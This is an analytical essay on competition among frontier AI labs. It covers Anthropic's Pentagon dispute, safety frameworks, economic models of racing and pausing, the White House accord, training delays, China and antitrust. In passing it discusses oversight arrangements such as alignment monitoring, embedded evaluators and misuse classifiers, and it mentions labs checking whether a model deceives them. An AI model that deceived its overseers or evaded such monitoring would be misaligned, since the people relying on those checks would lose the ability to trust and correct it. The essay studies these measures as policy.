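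All the companies did badly on existential safety, which covers their plans for controlling AI much more capable than today's, and none got more than a C-. In December 2025, the institute had given the eight companies it graded only Ds and Fs in this category (Fortune, 2025). The higher top grade could reflect either slight improvement at the best labs or slightly more lenient grading.

### The Pentagon dispute

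The best evidence that a mission-driven lab behaves differently under pressure is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military AI. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon but refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, after Amodei would not back down, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the company of endangering national security and threatened to punish it. Fortune (2026) reports that the following week the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with the military and defense contractors.

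OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon almost immediately. It accepted a clause allowing use for "any lawful purposes", which Anthropic had resisted, but said the contract also ruled out use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and certain high-stakes automated decisions. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, the company said it would keep control of its safety systems and have its own security-cleared staff work with the government. It claimed its agreement had more safeguards than Anthropic's.

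If OpenAI is right, Anthropic's refusal made little difference to what the military can do with AI, but there are reasons to doubt OpenAI's claim. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations points out that OpenAI said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but didn't expect to need to. An expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026) adds that the contract isn't public, and that neither company's terms forbid mass surveillance of foreigners. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's terms and punished Anthropic, so it evidently saw some difference between the two companies' terms, though that difference may have been mainly about who decides whether a use is acceptable.

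Google, SpaceX and several other companies have reportedly also agreed to allow any lawful use of their AI on classified networks. The armed forces therefore still have frontier AI, and Anthropic's stand changed its own conduct much more than that of the armed forces.

Anthropic lost military business over the stand, and in March it sued to have the designation reversed. But the publicity sent the Claude app to the top of Apple's chart of free apps in the United States, according to The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026). A purely commercial company might also take a principled stand if it expected customers to reward it, though Anthropic could hardly have counted on that while the president was threatening it.

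The refusal may also have influenced OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that Altman had publicly supported the limits Anthropic wanted and that many OpenAI employees signed an open letter backing Amodei. Without that pressure, OpenAI might have asked for fewer safeguards or announced none. Hiring the same kind of people tends to make labs alike, but it also means that one lab's stand can embarrass another lab's managers in front of their own staff.

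Refusing a customer is easier than holding back a model while rivals catch up, but holding back matters most in a race. Anthropic also does military work. The panel for the Future of Life Institute criticized the company's "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed many civilians.

### How a race to the top is meant to work

Defenders of mission-driven labs have a good reply to the objection that these labs do nothing distinctive. If such a lab succeeds, its rivals copy it, so it should look like them. This process is called the race to the top, and it works through several channels.

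Amodei particularly emphasizes recruitment. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has tried to hire joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. He asks these recruits to "please tell the companies you turned down" that this practice was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is plausible, since good researchers are scarce and labs don't want to keep losing them for a reason they could easily remove. But Amodei gives no figures, and his rivals haven't confirmed his account.

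Mowshowitz suspects that the signal may be partly false. People who want a job at Anthropic need to fit its culture, so they have a reason to praise whatever the company is proud of. A rival may then overestimate how much researchers care. Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good anyway, and a safeguard that a rival adopts by mistake can still be useful. A bigger limitation is that candidates can respond only to what they know about. They will have heard of a public safety policy, but few could judge how thoroughly a lab searches for signs that its model is deceiving it.

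Customers and journalists can add pressure in the same way, but they have the same difficulty seeing what goes on inside a lab. Published methods can spread without pressure. If Anthropic describes a good way to block questions about biological weapons, a rival can use it without caring about Anthropic's reputation, provided the method is cheap enough. Finally, governments can turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty, and only the law constrains a company that has no interest in safety and no trouble hiring.

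Success through any of these channels is very hard to measure. Suppose outsiders could establish that Anthropic-like labs have a 15% risk of catastrophe and their rivals 16%. If the rivals would have been at 16% anyway, a careful lab with a one-in-three chance of winning reduces the total risk by only 0.33 points. If they would have been at 20% without the lab's example, the same lab reduces the total risk by 4.33 points, 13 times as much. Both calculations leave out any risk the lab adds by joining the race. The present gap between the labs is the same in both cases, so one has to look at history to tell which is true.

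### How safety frameworks spread

Frontier safety frameworks, in which labs set out how they will handle catastrophic risks, have the best-documented history. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company says it hoped other companies would introduce similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or inform laws.

OpenAI published a framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. By March 2026 Williams and Freund counted 11 companies besides Anthropic with similar policies, and wrote that many had modeled theirs on Anthropic's. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act now require frontier developers to write and publish such frameworks, less than three years after Anthropic voluntarily adopted the first one.

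Anthropic deserves some of the credit for the spread of safety policies among AI labs, but others were encouraging them too. METR, then called ARC Evals, was already promoting such policies and helped Anthropic with its own. In the autumn of 2023 the British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before a summit at Bletchley Park. That October, only five weeks after Anthropic's policy came out, OpenAI announced that a new team would write a policy on catastrophic risks, so it had probably been thinking about one already. Google DeepMind published its framework days before a summit in Seoul at which 16 companies promised to publish frameworks of their own.

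Without Anthropic, most of the leading labs would probably still have had some kind of written framework by the end of 2024, though Anthropic may have brought the first ones forward by several months. But the entry condition depends on how safe the labs are when somebody builds transformative AI. If that happens in 2030, it hardly matters whether OpenAI wrote its first framework in 2023 or 2024, unless the extra practice made the later versions better.

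Anthropic's influence on what the frameworks contain may have been more important. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also tied safeguards to levels of dangerous ability, and legislators had working examples to draw on. A British official with no existing framework to consult might have asked only for general statements of principle. But a company's own policy may also have been a poor starting point for a law, because the company sets the thresholds and mostly judges for itself whether it has crossed them. Without such examples, legislators might have considered outside licensing instead.

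Writing a framework is also much easier than becoming safe. The Future of Life Institute found that companies had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who makes decisions. xAI had a framework but still received a failing grade, and the institute's panel saw no evidence that it had a meaningful safety team.

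Actual safeguards are better evidence of influence than documents. To meet its own rules, Anthropic developed filters, called classifiers, that scan users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous material about chemical and biological weapons. It began using them under its stricter safety standard in May 2025, and it says some other companies have since introduced similar filters. The benefit is fairly concrete, because every model with a working filter is one fewer that an attacker can use. But Anthropic doesn't claim that its rivals would never have built these filters, and those rivals had their own reasons to avoid helping terrorists.

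Anthropic also admits that part of its plan failed. It had hoped that when a model crossed a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act together. The evidence turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had come out before the trial finished.

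Bad practices may spread the same way good ones do. Anthropic added its exception for careless competitors in October 2024, and Google and OpenAI added their own clauses about competitors within the next six months. The timing doesn't prove that they copied Anthropic, since each had the same commercial reasons. But if Anthropic deserves credit for the spread of frameworks because its own came first, it may also deserve some blame for the spread of these exceptions. Williams and Freund worried that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite would give other companies another excuse to weaken their commitments.

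The history supports a modest version of the race-to-the-top argument. Rivals copy a careful lab's practice when it is visible and fairly easy to adopt, and laws can then require it of the labs that don't. There is much less evidence that rivals copy practices that would make them lose a lead.

### Whether the top is high enough

Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's standards too low to justify the speed it adds to the race, and his objection could hold even if every rival copied them perfectly. But inadequate standards can still be worth spreading. If copying Anthropic cut every lab's risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, the remaining danger would be appalling, but the improvement would be larger than almost anything else a company could achieve. The value of the example depends on how much it reduces the risk, however high the remaining risk is. So Mowshowitz's argument also needs the premise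 that Anthropic's standards reduce the risk only slightly, or by less than its participation in the race increases it.

Whether the premise holds probably depends on the danger. With misuse, each improvement helps a little. A filter that stops 90% of people seeking help with a weapon is much better than one that stops 50%, even if neither is good enough. With controlling a superintelligence, a method that almost works may be no more use than one that gets halfway. If no lab has a method that works, as in Anthropic's pessimistic scenarios, rivals have little to copy.

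Others share Mowshowitz's doubt that any lab has such a method. The experts who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute judged even the constructive attempts at existential safety, including Anthropic's classifiers, "entirely inadequate". Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite believing that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He says the best plan he knows of is to get lucky or to get AI systems to solve the problem for us.

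A lab can raise its own standards, and its rivals may follow. It can also publish research that lets others become safer than it is, or support laws stricter than its own policy, so the benefit of its example can vary. Amodei argues that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, and he has now proposed legal limits on how fast labs may advance. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't.

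Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race and put its effort into advocacy or alignment research that it gives away. None of its rivals is likely to do that, and he wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would.

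## What a lab achieves by slowing down, alone or with its rivals

A careful lab can slow down without leaving the race. Unilateral restraint means one developer slows down or adds safeguards without a promise from its rivals to do the same. This lowers p, the lab's chance of being first, but it gives the lab time for safety work, which lowers C. It may also reduce some of the pressure on its rivals, which would lower A.

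Suppose the lab in the earlier examples slows down, which cuts its own risk from 15% to 12% and its chance of winning from one in three to one in four. The benefit of its taking part rises from 1.67 percentage points to 2. If its chance of winning fell to one in six instead, the benefit would drop to 1.33 points, and the lab would have done better not to slow down. These calculations leave out how the rivals respond.

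### Why racing labs refuse a delay that would help them all

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, compares labs that each choose their own speed with labs that follow a common rule. The paper covers the period between the first AI that can do a machine-learning engineer's job and the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. At full speed, each lab puts half its computing power into capability research and 5% into safety research, and the period lasts 18 months.

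Slowing down gives safety researchers time to learn more before each new level of capability arrives. In Gan's baseline, a year of their work cuts the danger at all later levels by almost two-thirds. But slowing down also means that the labs spend more months running systems that are already dangerous. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly risks of catastrophe. A total of 0.01 means about a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a total of 1.39 means a 75% chance. The value of a month, V, is the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay.

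A lab that arrives a month sooner gets its profits earlier, which is worth r, the monthly discount rate, and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, such as market leadership. When N labs are level, each has a 1/N chance of the prize, and arriving a month before the others raises that chance by about κ(N − 1)/N², where κ measures how much a head start matters. The prize makes up a share π of the industry's total value, and the labs split the rest equally. A level lab expects 1/N of the total, so the better chance of the prize is worth κ(N − 1)π/N as a proportion of what the lab expects.

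The extra danger weighs against these gains. If all N labs arrived a month sooner, they would add V to the hazard, so one lab alone adds V/N. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, but a lab deciding for itself counts only its own loss. It stops speeding up when that loss equals its gains:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying by N gives

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right side is the threshold that a month of delay must meet before a racing lab will accept it. Under a common rule, all the labs reach transformative AI at the same time, so none gains a head start, and they take into account the danger to everyone. They accept another month of delay whenever V is at least r.

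Gan sets the number of labs, N, at 3, r at 0.25% a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. With this κ, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. The two terms of the hurdle are 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, and 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5%. A racing lab therefore accepts a month's delay only if it lowers the hazard by about 0.083 (8.3% a month), which is 33 times the common rule's hurdle of 0.25%. Each of the three labs would refuse a month's delay that lowered the hazard by 0.05, although all three would gain if they delayed together.

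| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Three labs, common rule without a deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

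These figures are illustrations, not estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and Gan chose κ so that the labs in the model would race at that speed. The model therefore can't show that real labs race this hard, only how much the prize would have to matter if they do.

The common rule without a deadline is close to a complete halt, because Gan counts only what the labs are worth at the end. He leaves out patients who would have to wait longer for a cure, which understates the harm of delay, and everyone outside the industry whom a catastrophe would kill, which understates its benefit. It is easier to imagine a government adopting the rule with a deadline, but that rule removes 28 points of risk, well under half of what the rule without one removes.

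Gan also repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The common rule then cuts the risk to 3.8%, and a racing lab's hurdle falls to 1.7% a month, about seven times the common rule's. Racing is still much riskier than following the common rule, but the difference is 21 percentage points instead of 69. If the starting risk is below about 12%, or the period is shorter than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the labs choose to spend half their computing power on capability research. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5–10%, although they don't assume that AI advances this fast.

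### What one lab's restraint buys

If one of the three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06%, the level set by the common rule, and the other two remain free to choose, they cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the common rule would bring.

Most of that fall in risk comes from the restrained lab's own systems becoming safer. If its rivals hadn't reacted, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%. But the lab arrives around four years after the others, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1%.

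With a smaller cut, the lab gives up less but also achieves less. If it spends 10% on capability research, its rivals spend 46% and the risk is 68%. The lab finishes about ten months after them, and its chance of the prize falls to about one in five. If its chance of being first fell by the same proportion, the benefit of its taking part would stay the same only if the gap between its own risk and its rivals' grew from 5 percentage points to about 8.6. Ten extra months might be enough to widen the gap that much, but only if the most useful safety work doesn't take years.

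A lab that slows down slightly can cause its rivals to speed up. In Gan's model, this happens if the prize is less than half of the industry's value. With the model's baseline numbers, a small slowdown barely changes the rivals' speed.

Complete openness would work as well as the common rule. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about capabilities, no lab could get ahead, and each lab's research would speed up the whole industry and increase the danger. But companies publish late and keep their best ideas secret, and anything they publish also reaches foreign competitors.

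### How danger could hold labs back without a contract

In Gan's model, each lab chooses a speed once and keeps to it, so it can't punish a rival that cheats. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than the firms can. A disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced firm's AI exceeds what safety research can handle.

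Suppose racing together would raise both firms' profits by 10% a year, while keeping pace with safety research would raise them by 5%. The two firms are better off keeping pace only if racing carries more than about a 5% chance of disaster a year. That threshold is alarmingly high because the firms lose only their profits in a disaster. As Fudenberg and Koh note, pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about the harm to everyone else.

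The firms can sustain a slow pace without signing an agreement. If one pulls ahead, the other races until it has caught up, so the first firm gains only a brief advantage and faces more danger. When the danger is low, the threat of a race is too weak to deter either firm, and both race. When the danger is high, only the slow pace is stable. In between, both racing and the slow pace are stable, so what each firm does depends on what it expects the other to do.

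This middle case is the best argument for slowing down first. A lab that publicly slows down might change what its rivals expect, and could then achieve much more than the 27% in Gan's example. But the model has only two firms. With several American labs and more in China, it is harder to tell which one sped up and harder to retaliate against that lab alone.

Hidden capabilities undermine an arrangement between rivals to slow down. A company may use a new model internally for months before releasing it. The longer it does so, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival notices, and the more tempting it is to cheat. Faster safety research helps, because the firms then give up less growth by slowing down, but it never removes the possibility of a race.

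At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models firms that can never restart once they stop. In the model, the danger comes only from developing stronger AI, so two firms that have stopped can safely keep selling their existing AI.

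If each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither takes the technology past the level at which a firm would rather stop if its rival has stopped. Both know the other would follow, so either can stop first without fear of being left behind. If the rival learns of the stop late, the firm that stopped may fall too far behind before the rival follows. Each firm can then keep racing because it expects the other to, until disaster strikes, although neither wants this outcome.

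The firms also have to trust each other, since each may suspect that its rival will never stop, whatever the danger. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, while two sensible firms almost certainly stop when it is high. In between, faster detection can at first make things worse, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and see, and if both wait, neither stops. Detection has to become much faster before it helps again.

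These models suggest that inspections would help but wouldn't be enough. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and Musk all say they favor a slower pace, so each has some reason to think the others would slow down too. But Musk has sued Altman, and OpenAI and Anthropic grew out of disagreements about who could be trusted with AI.

### From the July letter to the White House accord

In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, urging the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI. Fudenberg and Koh count more than 1,300 signatures from computer scientists by September. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz describes the letter as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown rather than begin one.

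Amodei went further on September 12 with a three-step plan. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step, the only one it could take alone.

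Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, quotes his promise on evaluators: "we will do the same." Musk and Hassabis also expressed support. On September 21, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed shared national and international standards. It also lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals. OpenAI wants to use this researcher for alignment, among other things, but few inventions would speed up the race more.

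On September 29 the president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of its board that oversees the results

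The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It doesn't require companies to publish the audits, and it doesn't limit how fast they may develop AI. Gan therefore concludes that it wouldn't slow the race in his model, because each lab would still gain as much as before by speeding up.

Better auditing could still make the labs safer. If it led every lab in Gan's model to raise the share of its computing power used for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The labs would undo some of the improvement by racing faster, since speed is less dangerous for them when safety is better. A common rule combined with the same share for safety would reduce the chance of catastrophe to 4%.

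### The voluntary steps of November

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. The company moved pretraining from November to January, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). It wanted the time mainly to protect the model's files from theft and to improve its alignment work. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident prompted the decision.

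Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei sees this as a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

The embedded evaluators, from METR, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, have started work with employee-like access, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed some model launches until it improved its filters against misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring.

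OpenAI published its own principles the same day in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It proposes requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each of a series of agreed thresholds, starting with how well people can monitor a model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that the company did not say where the first threshold would be or how a developer would pass it. OpenAI also said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, even though this weakened its competitive position.

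Many of the measures that would slow the race most are still proposals.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Direct effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | In place | None |
| Embedded evaluators at OpenAI | Promised in September | None |
| White House accord | Signed by six companies | None |
| Six-week delay in pretraining at Anthropic | Under way | Slows one lab |
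| 14-day wait at Anthropic | Announced as an experiment | Slows one lab |
| Pause in training and evaluation at OpenAI | Carried out, according to OpenAI | Slows one lab |
| 60- to 90-day wait for all frontier labs | Proposed by Amodei for a federal law | Would slow all American labs |
| Government power to block training or release | Proposed by Amodei for a federal law | Would depend on how officials used it |
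| Safety checks at agreed thresholds | Proposed by OpenAI | Would depend on the thresholds |

The training delay is the best evidence so far that Anthropic will accept a disadvantage it could have avoided. Its safety policy doesn't require it to delay in a race as close as this one, and delaying risked disappointing its new shareholders. But nobody outside the company knows how ready it was to start in November, and the real test will come in January if the safety work isn't finished. Amodei has said that Anthropic would then delay further.

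How much the evaluators achieve depends on what happens when they find something wrong. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited by a lab can publish criticism, as METR has done, but can't stop a training run. Karpf also remarks that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

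Amodei's proposed law would provide some of the missing enforcement. It would require all frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators, and let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Because evaluators see models before the public does, they could also shorten the lag that Fudenberg and Koh worry about, but only if they were free to tell a regulator or the other labs what they found. Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's earlier study suggest that companies won't readily allow this.

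### Whether China would overtake

The usual objection to slowing down is that China wouldn't. Amodei gives this as one reason for rejecting a pause, since he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He believes the United States can slow down moderately without falling behind if it keeps restricting exports of advanced chips.

How much American labs can slow down without falling behind depends partly on the American lead, which is about three months over the best Chinese open-weight model and perhaps six months in cybersecurity. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much time different measures would gain.

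| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts, and they assume that labs maintain the waits throughout the period of rapid progress. Even so, they suggest that the 14-day wait would use at most about a third of a three-month lead. The longer wait could use all of it, unless China also slowed or chip controls widened the gap. Chinese labs learn from American models by distillation, so slower American progress would probably slow them somewhat too.

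Lifland accepts that the lead is short but, unlike people who want to keep racing, sees this as a reason to slow down. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than any US lead, so a slowdown within one country can't be enough. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to it.

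Scientific American reports that Anthropic has also suggested "a global coordination mechanism" for slowing or even pausing AI, loosely modeled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The leading labs would have to take part and prove that they had slowed. Checking this is harder than counting missiles, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told the magazine that he didn't consider the proposal a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. The six-week training delay is some evidence against his view, though it is a much smaller sacrifice than the kind of treaty Anthropic described would require.

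There has been a little progress between governments. Amodei welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help build the trust that *Racing to Ruin* finds important, though it doesn't slow anyone down.

### Whether competitors may agree to slow down

Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a promise to improve products more slowly looks much like such an agreement. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the case's name for the xAI business), alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about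 safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one.

A slowdown would make subscribers wait longer for better products. In Gan's model, a shared rule frees computing power to serve today's customers but delays improvements. He doesn't claim that customers would benefit overall.

A lab can still slow down by itself. Anthropic needed nobody's agreement to delay its training run. Firms could also slow down in the way Fudenberg and Koh describe, with each watching the other and deciding for itself. But antitrust law makes it riskier for them to discuss frankly what they expect of one another, which is one of the quickest ways to build trust.

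Joint standards fall in between. US Justice Department guidance says courts should weigh the benefits and harms of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting work instead of condemning them automatically. Gan suggests distinguishing agreements about safety and the pace of research from agreements about prices or output, but he doesn't claim an exemption would be harmless. Even the White House accord may raise antitrust concerns, because its signatories will meet regularly to set standards. The US Chamber of Commerce found in *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

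Putting the waiting period into law would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a limit set by Congress haven't conspired with one another. A law would also bind any lab that would have refused to sign an agreement. These are strong reasons to legislate, and Amodei himself says that some useful forms of coordination will need the government's support.

### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

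Regulatory capture happens when rules end up serving the companies they are supposed to control. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Other critics have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies.

In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) replies that everyone he knows who signed the July letter is sincere. He suspects that people look for hidden motives partly because the possibility that the danger is real frightens them. He may be right about the signatories, but sincere campaigners can still produce a rule that protects large companies. Asking which companies a particular rule would burden is more useful than asking about motives.

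The proposed waiting period would mainly burden the leaders, because it applies only to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. A startup with a weaker model would lose nothing and might catch up a little. But a small newcomer trying to reach the frontier might struggle to pay for risk assessments, licensed testers and embedded evaluators, which a company with billions of dollars in revenue can easily afford.

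Amodei has also asked for things that a company seeking protection would usually oppose. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas and doesn't want compliance with a federal law to shield companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agrees with both positions.

Suspicion of the labs' motives won't go away entirely, because keeping newcomers out might really reduce the danger. In Gan's main calculation, the chance of catastrophe is much higher with three or four racing labs than with two. A rule that discouraged new labs could therefore make both the world safer and the existing labs richer. That is a reason to let officials with no stake in the companies write the rules, and to judge a rule by its effects even when the people proposing it would profit.

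### Whether it is enough

Many people who want a slowdown think these steps are far too small. In September the mathematician Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving through thick fog at 90 kilometers an hour near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He likened Amodei's plan to slowing down to 50, but he thinks the driver needs to stop. After reading the November essay, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) that 85 would have been more accurate.

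He criticizes the 14-day wait for adding too little delay. Even if six more generations of models separate today's AI from a dangerous one, which he considers optimistic, six waits add up to only 84 days. Lifland's estimates are lower, at two to four weeks. The delay could be shorter partly because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait, so they lose only the extra speed the new one would have given them.

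The training delay looks even smaller by this measure. Lifland estimates from his model that it would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks and can use what they learn in the training run when it starts. Amodei calls the same delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a product that comes out six weeks late may lose a lot of customers even if the research that leads to dangerous AI hardly slows down.

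This makes the delay more useful as a test of Anthropic's sincerity than as a way to gain time. Whether or not anyone else slows down, the company could still do a lot of good by using the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal.

Lifland would gain time by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. Amodei prefers to block the training or release of models whose safeguards haven't kept up with their abilities, because companies would then have a reason to improve their safeguards. Johnson says he is open to both. A cap is easier to apply, since officials can measure computing power without first agreeing on how dangerous a model is. Under Amodei's approach, they would have to make that judgment each time, and the science of testing models is still poor. But a cap doesn't reward a lab for being careful, and a company could comply with it while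 spending almost nothing on safety.

These disagreements reflect different estimates of how long the safety work will take. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland doubts that a year or two is enough to learn with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI, even with AI's help. If Amodei is right, a slowdown by American companies could gain much of the time they need, especially if chip controls keep China behind. If Lifland is right, such a slowdown would postpone the danger without removing most of it, and the United States would also need an agreement with China.
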